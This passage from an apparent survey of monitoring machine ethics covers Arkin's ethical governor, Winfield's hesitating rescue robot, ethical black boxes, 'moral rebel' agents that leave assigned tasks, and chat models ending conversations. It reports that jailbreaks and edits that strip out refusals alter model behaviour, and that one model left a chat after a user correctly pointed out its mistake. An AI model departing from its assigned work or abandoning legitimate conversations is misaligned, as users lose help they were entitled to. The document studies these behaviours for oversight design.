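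The four levels are less independent than their separation suggests. The Spiritual level's distress signals come from the agent, so if the Conscious level doesn't recognise the emergency, the car doesn't call for help either. A bystander who sees the passenger slumped over, or a passenger who presses an emergency button, is a separate source of information. The hypervisor runs apart from the agent, but it loses much of that advantage if it relies on the agent's vision software to describe the road. Builders should therefore check which sensors, rules and maps the levels share, and test the levels together on the same conflicts. Multiplying the levels' separate miss rates is justified only if those tests support treating the misses as independent.

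### Arkin's governor and adaptor

Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology had already built something similar to parts of this model for military robots, though only in simulation. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes an "ethical governor" that checks an attack before it happens and an "ethical adaptor" that restricts the robot after an attack does more harm than expected.

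The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the actuators that carry it out. When the robot proposes to fire, one process turns sensor data and mission information into statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". A second process compares these statements with stored prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the shot. Otherwise, it checks whether the rules oblige the robot to fire, and blocks the shot if they don't. If they do, it searches through weapons and firing positions for a way to hit the target with as little harm to others as possible. When the governor blocks an action, it reports the constraint responsible to the robot's planning software and the human operator.

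In one simulated mission, a drone detected enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside a zone where it had permission to attack. Its controller was set to attack every enemy target it identified. The governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark, blocked the attack and reported the reason to the human commander.

This is a good design for catching forbidden actions. Like a check in a car's motor controller, it covers every command of one kind. Unlike simple firmware, it also translates signals into morally relevant statements. But the governor depends on that translation. If the map doesn't show the cemetery, the system never produces the statement about a landmark, and the governor never applies the prohibition. Arkin and colleagues assume that a robot can identify targets accurately and measure its own uncertainty, but they concede that in most situations this was beyond the technology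 of the time.

The governor can also resolve conflicts without reporting them. In another of the group's simulations, the rules required a drone to attack an enemy convoy near a hospital, an apartment building and an occupied taxi. The governor found a firing position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The mission's settings allowed that, so it approved the attack. Many people would call this an ethical conflict, but the governor handled it as an optimisation problem with an acceptable solution. A monitor that recorded only blocked actions would have recorded nothing from this mission.

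The adaptor works on consequences. It keeps a running total that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, and they make clear that the robot doesn't feel anything. After each attack, the robot compares the damage with the estimate it made beforehand. If the damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds

Guilt = a × (β − θ)

Here β measures the harm, θ is a threshold set for each robot at the start of the mission, and a is a factor between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the mission becomes more important. The adaptor calculates β as a weighted sum of four kinds of harm, plus any criticism from the operator. In the simulation, each civilian death had a weight of 1, civilian deaths beyond what the target's importance allowed had a weight of 50, and excess damage to buildings had a weight of 25. Any friendly casualty raised the total to its maximum.

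In the worked example, a robot helicopter bombed a target and expected no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then found two dead civilians, and the robot detected a badly damaged civilian building. With a set at 0.75 for a mission of medium importance, and no term for the threshold or for operator criticism, the sum was

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This exceeded the threshold for the bombs, the most destructive weapons on board, so the adaptor disabled them. The robot attacked its next target with missiles and again caused civilian casualties that it had not predicted. The total reached its maximum of 100, and the adaptor disabled every weapon. The robot could still do reconnaissance, but it could not fire again until the operator overrode the adaptor or people reviewed the mission.

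The two deaths contribute only 1.5 of the 57.75 points. The rest comes from the excess over what the robot had estimated and the mission allowed, so the adaptor mainly measures unexpected harm. A robot that correctly predicted heavy civilian casualties might add nothing to its total. The total also depends on the mission's importance. The same bombing would add 77 points on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance. Arkin and colleagues say that the numbers are arbitrary and serve only as a proof of concept, so someone would have to justify the numbers used in any real system.

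The adaptor is still one of the more complete designs for a monitor that responds to what it detects, because it specifies what to measure, when to act and what to do. Its restrictions also tighten gradually and never loosen during a mission, so an error in the total is more likely to leave the robot unable to fire than to let it do more damage. A care robot could use a similar mechanism to stop lifting patients after unexpected bruises but continue fetching water. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hopes to extend the approach to emotions such as compassion and remorse for robots that look after children or older people.

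The first two levels, the governor and the adaptor, both rely on the governor's damage estimator, because the adaptor compares the estimator's prediction with the actual damage. If the estimator regularly predicts too much harm, the governor may block some attacks unnecessarily, but the adaptor will rarely find that an attack did more damage than predicted. The adaptor can then fail to respond to real harm because of an error in the governor. Independent damage reports, like those from the ground forces in the example, correct the figure for actual damage but not the prediction.

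### The DREAM therapy robot

DREAM, a European project that ran from 2014 to 2019, developed robots for therapy with autistic children. The project planned to produce a self-monitoring subsystem that would check the robot's decisions from a higher level and prevent actions that could distress or harm a child. The title alone could give the impression that this was a working example of layered monitoring.

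DREAM's *D6.5 Self-monitoring sub-system* (2019) is a design study, written as a white paper because its contributors judged that the technology was not mature enough to build the subsystem. It lists what a self-monitoring robot would need, including the ability to recognise emotions and intentions, predict how its actions affect people, and contact someone outside when necessary. At the time, speech recognition worked poorly for young children, and researchers had trained emotion recognition mostly on people acting out emotions.

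Exposure therapy for a phobia, one of the paper's examples, shows why a simple distress detector would not be enough. The therapist gradually brings the patient closer to whatever causes the fear, so some distress is part of the treatment. A monitor that stopped the robot whenever a patient became distressed would stop the therapy. It would need information about the treatment plan, how this patient usually reacts and how much discomfort is reasonable at this stage, because the same heart rate could be a warning in one session and a sign of progress in another.

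The project's actual robots acted mostly on their own, but a therapist could override an action just before the robot carried it out. This arrangement has two levels, the robot and a therapist who can observe the child directly and knows the aims of the treatment. The therapist is therefore less likely to make the same mistakes as the robot than a second program using the robot's own cameras would be, but someone has to pay attention throughout every session.

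DREAM also considers having the robot ask a person to decide only when it detects an ethical situation. This would scale better, but detecting the situation already requires much of the sensing and reasoning that the robot lacks. The Spiritual level has the same problem whenever it relies on the machine to ask for help.

### Approval in stages

The bodies that decide which machines may operate, and under what conditions, can also monitor whole fleets from outside. The philosophers David Danks and Alex John London proposed in 2017 that regulators should approve driverless cars much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Rea (2017) summarises the stages in *Model Driverless Car Regulations After Drug Approval Process, AI Ethics Experts Argue*. The car drives first in simulated environments, then in a limited real environment with trained human "co-pilots", and then under monitored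 permits, with fewer restrictions as it meets its performance goals. Monitoring continues after approval.

The reason for the analogy is that ordinary vehicle tests assume a known context. A brake test specifies the speed, the surface and the maximum stopping distance. With ordinary cruise control, the driver judges whether the road is suitable. A driverless car has to make that judgment itself, and London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that regulators have no standard for testing whether it can. They also ask how reliably the car follows the relevant norms once it has identified a context, and how quickly it can correct itself after identifying the wrong one. A medical emergency in the back seat changes the context, and a car that doesn't recognise this will keep driving normally, even if it has passed every conventional test.

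London and Danks therefore want testers to create difficult conditions on purpose. They consider it relatively uninformative to say that a car has driven two million miles without an accident, because that leaves out where and in what conditions it drove. Two million accident-free miles are also almost no evidence of how the car would handle an ethical conflict, such as a passenger who needs it to speed, because it may never have faced one.

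Davison and colleagues object that software keeps changing, so a car on the road may soon differ from the one that passed the trials. A manufacturer can update a car overnight, whereas a drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval. This is a fair criticism of the analogy, but London and Danks had largely anticipated it. They propose that regulators approve an "ensemble" of the hardware, the software and the conditions in which the developer expects the car to work. A change to any of these calls for a new evaluation. For example, if a delivery truck that drove fixed routes between depots starts delivering to any address in a city, it needs a new evaluation even if its code hasn't changed.

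The remaining objection is the cost of repeated evaluation. A manufacturer that releases an update every two weeks would need 26 evaluations a year. Simulated tests can be repeated quickly, but supervised road trials take longer. Even a small change to a learned system can alter its behaviour in situations that seem unrelated. Regulators would need a rule for which updates require only simulation, and the manufacturer would have an incentive to call most of its updates minor.

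The World Economic Forum (2018) published a similar proposal that directly covers updates. Testers would put human drivers and the driving software through the same scenarios many times, and certify any car that did at least as well as the people. This works for avoiding collisions, where everyone agrees which result is better. But human drivers would probably disagree about whether to speed for a sick passenger, and their average speed doesn't show what the car ought to do.

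### Certifiers and monitoring after sale

As an alternative to drug-style trials, Davison and colleagues suggest a certifying body like Underwriters Laboratories, the American organisation that has tested electrical products for safety since the 1890s. Such a body can employ specialists and revise its standards without waiting for a legislature. But a certificate also applies to one version of a product, so changing software is just as much of a problem. Underwriters Laboratories inspects factories to check that products still match the certified design. For software, a certifier could compare a digital fingerprint of the running program with that of the certified one. This would reveal an unapproved update, but not a certified program in a situation its testers never considered.

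A certifier also needs something to measure. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues describe a method for characterising an autonomous weapon's legal and ethical readiness, to help reduce harm to civilians. International humanitarian law gives them a written starting point, while designers of care robots and driverless cars have no single body of law that covers as many of their hard cases.

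In 2020, the year after the proposal, Underwriters Laboratories (now called UL) published UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles. It requires the developer to provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and to keep checking the argument's assumptions while the vehicles are in use. This is close to the continuing review that London and Danks wanted, but the standard doesn't cover the ethical aspects of a product's behaviour. A developer could meet it without deciding what the car should do for a passenger in an emergency.

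Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 72 would not directly cover the car in the example, because the Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to the EU's separate rules on vehicle approval. Where Article 72 does apply, it requires evidence about performance and compliance, which a provider can supply without testing whether the system detects a conflict between duties.

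California's SB 813 is closer to the independent certifier that Davison and colleagues had in mind. As introduced in 2025, the bill would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems. Developers could use a certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would give them a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the least demanding certifier, so much would depend on how closely the state supervises the certifiers.

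## A robot that hesitated between two people in danger

Certifiers and regulators judge a machine largely from outside, so a sign of ethical conflict that shows in its movements would be especially useful to them. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a possible example from an experiment at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The researchers programmed a small wheeled robot to keep others from falling into a hole. When two were in danger at once, it often turned back and forth between them and reached neither.

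### The consequence engine

The robot chooses its movements using a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicts the result of each possible action. The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and can change the controller's choice. Every half second, it takes the current positions and headings of everyone in the area and simulates the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible actions. Computing power limits the number of actions. The simulation runs about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second is enough for 30 ten-second predictions.

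The engine then scores the danger in each predicted outcome. In an example from Winfield and colleagues, a robot and a person are both approaching a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

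The robot chooses its action using a rule with two branches. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. In the table, moving ahead right lowers the person's danger from 10 to 4, so the second branch applies and the robot causes a minor collision it would normally avoid. This resembles the part of Asimov's first law that forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction.

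The real robot used a more gradual version of the rule. Its 30 actions were points on a grid that it could drive to, and each point had a score. The score favoured points closer to the robot's own goal, and more strongly favoured points closer to anyone the engine predicted would fall. The robot drove towards the point with the best total. Half a second later the engine started again from the new positions, with no memory of its previous choice.

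### One person in danger, then two

The researchers used e-pucks, robots about 7 cm across, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm with a virtual hole 60 cm square. Other e-pucks stood in for people. They had no information about the hole and drove straight at it, but they turned away from obstacles, so the ethical robot could save one by driving into its path. A camera system tracked every robot, and the engine ran on a laptop. The robot therefore didn't have to use its own sensors to work out where the hole was or who was in danger, which would be much of the difficulty on a real street.

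On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. With one proxy present, it diverted the proxy in every run. For the third trial, the researchers started two proxies at equal distances from the hole. Over 33 runs, the robot saved both proxies in 3, one in 16 and neither in 14, according to Winfield's own account, *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014).

The 14 failures are surprising because the robot had time to save at least one proxy. Winfield saw on the videos that the robot would start towards one proxy, turn towards the other almost immediately, and lose the time it needed to reach either. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) explains that the engine runs continuously and can change the decision every half second. When the two options are nearly equal, a small change in position is enough to reverse the choice. Chance differences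 helped in the more successful runs. For example, one proxy might start slightly earlier, so the engine detected its danger first and the robot was already on its way when the engine detected the danger to the other.

The researchers chose not to add a rule for breaking ties because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis, not an engineering one. But the two proxies were identical, and saving either would have been better than saving neither, so this reason is weaker here than it would be if an engineer were deciding whether a child comes before an adult. A rule to stay with the first target would not have implied that one life mattered more. A reader commenting on Winfield's blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) pointed out that Asimov had described a similar solution in *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot facing equal harms picks one option at random and sticks to it.

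This is an ethical conflict within a single rule, like the case of the two drowning people. But in three runs the robot saved both proxies, so strictly there was no conflict in those runs, because it could meet both requirements. Anyone using such runs to test a monitor must first decide whether "conflict" means that the second rescue was impossible or only that the two rescues competed for time.

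### Turning hesitation into a monitor

A workload monitor would probably have missed this conflict, which showed in the robot's path. The robot had the same set of possible actions in every trial, so the engine ran about as many simulations when the choice was easy as when the options were nearly tied.

To measure it, a monitor could record the robot's target every half second, meaning the person it is currently trying to reach. A switch is a change from one person to the other. The monitor then calculates

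switch rate = switches in the last 3 seconds ÷ 3

The engine updates twice a second, so the robot cannot switch more than twice a second. A threshold of one switch per second would raise an alarm after three switches within three seconds. An alarm after a single switch would be too sensitive, because a robot that saves one person and then goes to help the other also switches once.

Winfield and colleagues give the timing of one run in which the robot saved neither proxy. The engine detected danger to both at 5.7 seconds and still favoured neither at 7.6 seconds. By 10.5 seconds the robot had missed its chance to save either, and at 14.8 seconds it was turning back towards its own goal. Winfield and colleagues did not publish the robot's target at each update, so the targets below are invented to show how the monitor would work.

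| Time (seconds) | Target | Switches in last 3 seconds | Switch rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | First person | 0 | 0 | No alarm |
| 6.2 | Second person | 1 | 0.33 | No alarm |
| 6.7 | Second person | 1 | 0.33 | No alarm |
| 7.2 | First person | 2 | 0.67 | No alarm |
| 7.7 | Second person | 3 | 1.00 | Alarm |

The alarm comes 2.8 seconds before the robot has missed its chance, which is too little time for a remote supervisor to look at the scene and choose. A program could hold the robot to its current target, but that would be enforcement, and it might still be too late because the robot covers at most 28 cm in that time.

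A simple probability model helps set the threshold. Suppose the robot is completely undecided and picks either person with equal probability at each update. Three seconds contain six updates, so the chance of at least three switches is 42/64, or about 66%. Now suppose the robot has a clear preference, and noise in the tracking changes its target at only 10% of updates. The chance of three or more switches falls to about 1.6%. A robot that spent all its time on such choices would still raise about 19 false alarms an hour, because each hour contains 1,200 three-second periods. Requiring four switches would cut this to between one and two an hour, but the monitor would catch only 34% of the periods in which the robot was completely undecided.

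An outside observer also has trouble counting how often the robot switches targets, because a camera records the robot's heading and not its target. The robot needs time to turn, so if the target changes every half second, it may drive between the two people. A camera that takes one picture a second could even catch the same target each time and record no switches. The robot's own log of selected actions gives a more reliable count, but an outsider may not have access to it. From video alone, it may be easier to measure how long the robot takes to commit to one person.

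### Hesitation without conflict, and harm without hesitation

Nothing in the engine's arithmetic limits the switching to moral choices. Two parcels rolling towards a ditch would produce the same pattern if they exerted the same pull on the robot. This could also be tested in the original arena by placing the robot's goal directly behind the hole. The routes to the left and right would then be equally long, and the robot might waver between them with nobody in danger. None of the three trials included such a comparison.

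The monitor could ignore cases like these by counting switches only while the engine predicts danger for two people. But those two predictions already reveal the conflict, so the monitor doesn't need the switching to detect it. Switching is probably more useful as evidence that the robot is handling the conflict badly. As a detector of conflict, it would miss many cases. If it flagged only the 14 runs in which both proxies fell, it would overlook the 16 in which the robot saved only one.

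A robot can also choose badly without hesitating. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine in a simulated 5-by-5 grid and used model checking to examine the possible runs. One of the two people never fell into the hole, while the other fell with a probability of about 72%. The robot always began by moving to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and from there the hole often lay between it and the second person. This was an accident of the set-up, but it consistently disadvantaged the same person. Model checking revealed the problem, which a monitor that counted switches would have missed.

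Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) reports an experiment in which a very simple change to an ethical robot's logic made it competitive or aggressive towards the proxy human. A robot altered in this way could deliberately pursue a harmful action without hesitating.

### What later designs did to the sign

Later versions of the robot used a different way of choosing, which affects whether hesitation would still be visible. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, used NAO robots, which are small humanoids. About once a second, an "ethical layer" compared a few possible destinations and scored each by how far everyone would end up from danger. The score for a person who ended up d metres from the danger was

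q = 1/(1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

which is close to 0 at the danger itself and close to 1 from about 75 cm away.

When two people walked towards two different dangers, the robot saved the slower one. Vanderelst and Winfield had not foreseen this, and they accept that it could count as unethical, since a reasonable rescuer would first help whoever was closest to danger. To see how this can happen, suppose, using invented distances, that the robot can stop the slow person 1 m from danger, for a score of 0.999, or the fast person 0.5 m from danger, for a score of 0.924. The person it doesn't stop reaches the danger and scores 0.076. The total is 1.075 if it stops the slow person and 1.000 if it stops the fast one, so it goes to the slow person, although that person might have been safe for a while longer. When both people walked at the same set speed, small random differences decided whom the robot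 tried to save.

Vanderelst and Winfield describe no switching in these runs, but some hesitation may have remained. In *Could we make a moral machine?*, Winfield (2016) captioned a video of a robot facing two people in danger "our indecisive robot can save them both". Indecision probably did less harm in this design because the NAO could walk more than two and a half times as fast as the people it was protecting, while the e-puck's top speed was only about 1.4 times that of the proxies.

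In the published version of the design (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017), the ethical layer guards against needless switching by imposing the best action only if its score beats the next best by at least 0.2. The paper's four experiments involve only one proxy human, so they do not show what happens with two. In the example above, the scores for the two rescues differ by just 0.075, so the layer would impose neither. The safeguard makes sense as protection against noise, but here the robot might continue on its existing course and help nobody, with no visible wavering to reveal the unresolved conflict.

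A monitor for this design should therefore raise an alarm when two people are in danger and the scores of the best rescue for each differ by less than 0.2. Every change of design requires recalibrating the monitor. The old alarm threshold would not work here. An engine that updates once a second can switch targets at most once a second, so the robot would have to switch at every update to set off the alarm.

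### The ethical black box

Video showed that the e-puck hesitated, but explaining why requires a record of what the engine calculated. In 2017, Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed keeping such a record in an "ethical black box" modelled on aircraft flight recorders. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes the device as storing the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning in the moments before an accident, along with other relevant data. The proposal left open what exactly to record, how often, and how to protect people's privacy.

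Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, answered part of this with a draft open standard. It defines three types of record. One identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person. Another lists how many records the box holds and the dates of the oldest and newest. The third, which takes up most of the storage, covers the robot's operation:

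| Kind of data | Examples in the draft | Use in explaining the hesitation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Touch, infrared, camera pictures, sound | Where the two people were |
| Movement | Commanded and actual position of each motor | Whether the robot turned as instructed |
| Communication | Text commands and replies, Wi-Fi signal | Whether anyone gave it an order |
| Decisions | A decision code with a reason | Which person it was heading for, and why |

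Every item in this table is optional. The draft requires little more than the time and a checksum in each operational record, so a manufacturer could follow it and still leave out the decisions. Even the decision field might not explain the hesitation if it held only the chosen action, because the robot hesitated over a near tie between that action and a rejected one. The box should also store the scores of the rejected actions, perhaps in one of the fields that the draft lets manufacturers define. Storing thirty four-byte scores twice a second would take less than a megabyte an hour.

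When the storage is full, the box overwrites its oldest records. One of the draft's examples describes a box that holds 400 records. At one record per half-second decision, that covers 200 seconds, more than enough for a 21-second run. But if the robot keeps moving for half an hour before anyone arrives, it generates another 3,600 records, and a box of that size would overwrite all its records of the accident.

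The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which protects only against accidental damage. Someone with access to the box could alter a record and calculate a matching checksum. This is a serious gap if the manufacturer holds the data and has a reason to hide a fault.

### Investigating a robot accident

Accident investigators ask what happened, why, and what would prevent it from happening again. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) apply these questions to an invented case. A neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed at home, and paramedics find her care robot wandering, apparently aimlessly. The robot should have called for help when she fell, but it did not.

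With a full set of the later draft's records, an investigator could narrow down the cause. Camera pictures would show whether the woman was in view. If she was, and the decision code never changed, the robot probably failed to recognise the fall. If the code shows an attempt to call while the Wi-Fi signal was zero, the robot recognised the fall but the connection failed. Both faults look like inaction from outside, but the first calls for better detection and the second for a backup connection.

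The team also planned mock accidents with real robots as part of a project called RoboTIPS, and this work was still under way in 2020. Staged accidents are a stronger test than an invented story because the organisers know what went wrong. They can give the logs to investigators who don't know the cause and check whether the investigators find it. Logs alone will not always be enough. Air accident investigators also interview witnesses and study maintenance and company procedures, and similar inquiries might be needed to discover, for example, that a care robot failed because somebody switched off its fall alarm after too many false alarms.

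### What a recorder can replace

A recorder can let investigators explain an episode afterwards, so the monitor doesn't have to. A live monitor has to classify the episode within seconds from a few measurements, while investigators can spend weeks on it with much more data. Engineers could also use the recordings to develop monitors, by running several thresholds over the same episodes and counting the alarms without putting anyone in danger again.

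But a recorder cannot help the person who is falling. The draft standard requires the box to be passive, with data flowing only from the robot to the box, so that a fault in the box cannot affect the robot. A separate monitor could read the same data and alert a supervisor without breaking this rule, but sending its verdict back to the robot's controller would break it. Winfield and his co-authors note that even letting a robot consult its own box to answer "Why did you just do that?" would violate the principle.

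A recorder also does not pick out the episodes that deserve attention. Investigators usually start with a reported injury or near miss. If a robot wavers for four seconds and then reaches a patient just in time, nobody may report anything, although the same fault could be fatal the next day. A live monitor could flag the episode and stop the recorder from overwriting the surrounding minutes. That would also allow most of the sound and pictures from a private home to be discarded sooner, since the monitor needs only the robot's target at each update.

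## Agents that protest, refuse or ask for help

Winfield's robot hesitated, but nobody had designed the hesitation as a signal, so an outsider had to work out what it meant. Designers can also build in signals deliberately, by having an agent object to an order, abandon a task, leave a conversation or call for a person, as Davison and colleagues intended at their "Spiritual" level. These signals are much easier to notice than a change in processor load, but their value depends on what triggers them and how people react.

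### A robot that pleads for its tower

In experiments published in 2014, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University had participants tell a humanoid NAO robot to knock down towers of aluminium cans. The robot had just built one of these, a red tower, in front of them and had made a show of pride in it. When the robot protested against destroying the red tower, about half the participants left it standing. When the robot did not protest, every participant had the tower knocked down, according to *When Robots Object*, a 2015 follow-up by Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz.

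The robot protested more strongly with each order. It first replied that it had just built the tower, then that it had worked really hard on it. At the third order it said "Please, no", knelt with its head in its hands and made sobbing noises. At the fourth it shuffled towards the tower with its head down and knocked it over, so it always obeyed participants who kept insisting.

The follow-up tested whether the robot's voice caused the effect. Half of the 42 students heard the robot speak, and the other half read its words on a laptop, with a sad-face emoticon in place of the sobs. Eight of 21 spared the tower after the spoken protest and 11 of 21 after the written one. The difference is not statistically significant, but the groups were small, and a rough 95% interval runs from 16 percentage points more students sparing the tower after speech to 44 points more after writing. Briggs and colleagues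 also ran a Bayesian analysis and concluded that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, even though fewer students spared the tower after the spoken protest. It is safer to conclude that a written protest can work too.

The robot's looks may not matter much either. Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, found no significant difference between a humanoid and a non-humanoid robot.

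Briggs and his colleagues suspect that people respond to the objection and the reason for it. Of the 11 people who spared the tower after a written protest, ten cited the robot's reluctance. But both versions combined a reason with pleading and a display of distress, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Distress alone may affect how people respond. In experiments by Marieke Wieringa at Radboud University, described in Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, people were more likely to feel guilty about shaking a robot if it cried or enlarged its eyes.

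The tower robot had no conflict to report, because an experimenter was controlling it remotely and following a script. Many participants still gave way to its objection, and they would presumably do the same for a false alarm. Many others overrode it, although they had to topple only one tower and two others were available. A nurse with a full ward would have much stronger reasons to insist, so an agent's objection should also go to somebody other than the person who gave the order.

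### Leaving the assigned task

An agent can go further and depart from its orders. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares five designs for a simulated rescue vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid. Each scenario had five victims, five 4-by-4 hazard zones and a safe haven. A user assigned one victim to the vehicle, which could carry two people and had to pick up each victim within 45 time units. Entering a hazard cell counted as a norm violation.

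All five designs used the same planner and differed only in their rules for changing the plan along the way. "Utilitarian" here means judging by results, and "deontic" means following rules. Each design ran on the same 1,000 random scenarios. The last column shows the results when hazard cells added no time.

| Design | Picks up other victims on the way | Avoids hazard zones | Checks that a detour leaves time for the assigned victim | Assigned victim rescued |
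|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes, at most one | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The designs that pick up other victims score each possible detour with this formula:

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

The vehicle considers a detour only if it has room and the other victim is within five cells. The utilitarian agent takes the detour if it would raise the current score. A five-step detour over safe ground loses 5 points for time and gains 50 for the person on board, so it nearly always passes this test. But the agent calculates the score as of pick-up, so it leaves out the assigned victim's death if the delay later causes it. The dutiful agent also checks for this.

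Keeping the commitment did not reduce the number of victims rescued overall. The dutiful agent rescued an average of 1.540 victims per scenario, against 1.361 for the utilitarian-deontic agent, and neither entered a hazard zone. In a second condition, each hazard cell took six time units to enter instead of one. The amoral agent's success rate fell to 72.6% because its direct routes became slow, while the deontic and dutiful agents stayed at about 81%. The utilitarian agent had the most norm violations and the lowest rate of assigned rescues.

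The 81% figure probably obscures the hardest cases. No two cells on the grid are more than 38 steps apart, so 45 time units are always enough for a direct drive when hazards add no travel time. The five hazard zones cover at most 20% of the grid (80 of 400 cells), slightly less when they overlap, and the deontic and dutiful agents failed in about 19% of scenarios. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues don't break these failures down, but the match suggests that in most of them the assigned victim was inside a hazard zone and the agent would not go in. If so, the duty to rescue conflicted with the ban on entering, and each such case appears in the results as a failed rescue with perfect norm compliance, even though many people would want the vehicle to drive into the smoke.

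An observer who knows the assignment can easily detect a departure from it, but judging whether the departure is right is harder. In the paper's example, the user assigns the vehicle to a victim called John, and on the way it passes near another victim, Sheila. Suppose John has 35 time units left and the detour to Sheila takes 5. If the drive from Sheila to John takes 28, the vehicle reaches him with 2 units to spare. If it takes 32, he dies before the vehicle arrives. The vehicle makes the same turn towards Sheila in both cases, and a steering fault could also cause it.

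To tell these apart, a monitor needs the positions, the deadline, the hazard map and the rule the designers wanted the agent to follow. Without that rule, it can't determine whether leaving John is a malfunction or the intended behaviour of a utilitarian agent. The simplest remedy is for the agent to record which rule changed its plan and the numbers it used, so that the monitor can check the calculation.

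Watching for departures from the task also misses every conflict that the agent settles in favour of the task. For example, a dutiful agent that leaves Sheila behind because it has no time to spare keeps driving towards John, so there is no departure to detect.

### Models that can end a conversation

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave two of its public chat models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end a conversation. In its announcement, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025), the company said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status and described the feature as an easy precaution in case it does. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had shown a strong preference against harmful tasks and a pattern of apparent distress with users who sought harmful content. It also tended to end harmful conversations in simulations when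 it could.

Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic directs it not to end a chat if people might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can start a new chat at once, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter tried to trigger the feature, but the model kept chatting.

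With a threshold this high, an ended chat may be fairly good evidence of persistent abuse, but a monitor can infer very little from a chat that continues. The exception for people at risk also hides a case that a monitor should catch. If an abusive user seems suicidal, Claude has a reason to end the chat and a much stronger reason to stay. Claude is sensibly instructed to keep the chat open, so the conflict doesn't show up in the count of ended chats.

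In October 2026 Anthropic banned sustained, needless cruelty towards its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that the ban exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and model testing. Geo News' *Anthropic's new policy allows Claude to end abusive conversations* (2026) reports that Anthropic will enforce the ban mainly through Claude's ability to end the chat. Ending a chat now also implies that the user broke a rule, so ending one by mistake is more serious.

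In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) measured how often models leave a conversation when given the option. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and had other models continue them. Those models could leave by calling a software tool, writing a set phrase, or answering a direct question about whether they wanted to leave. They left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. After allowing for false exits and for the effect of reading another model's replies, Ensign and colleagues estimate a real-world range of 0.06% to 7%. Even the corrected range spans a factor of more than 100, so a count of exits means little until someone has calibrated it for the model and the exact wording.

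Models often left after harmful requests or abuse from users, but one also left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake, and others left when the user pretended to be the assistant. A monitor that treated every exit as an ethical conflict would misclassify the last two kinds.

A monitor should record both refusals and exits, because they don't always occur together. The researchers estimate that up to 13% of the real conversations led to an exit without a refusal. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, lowered the refusal rate but tended to raise the exit rate.

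### The case against self-reported conflict

A displayed sign is only as reliable as the detector inside the agent that triggers it. The tower robot had no detector, and the rescue vehicle's rules depended on a correct map and correct deadlines. With language models, even how the question is asked can produce the sign. Ensign and colleagues found that false exits inflated the rate by about 22% when they asked the direct question, and that the order of the two answers could strongly affect the result.

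Developers and users can also train or edit a model to add or remove behaviours such as protest and refusal. Some users alter the internal workings of open models to stop them refusing. When Ensign and colleagues tested altered versions of one model, exits without a refusal rose from 3% to as much as 31% under some exit methods. But when the exit method was a direct question, exits fell in two of the three altered versions. Removing one behaviour may therefore unintentionally make another more or less common.

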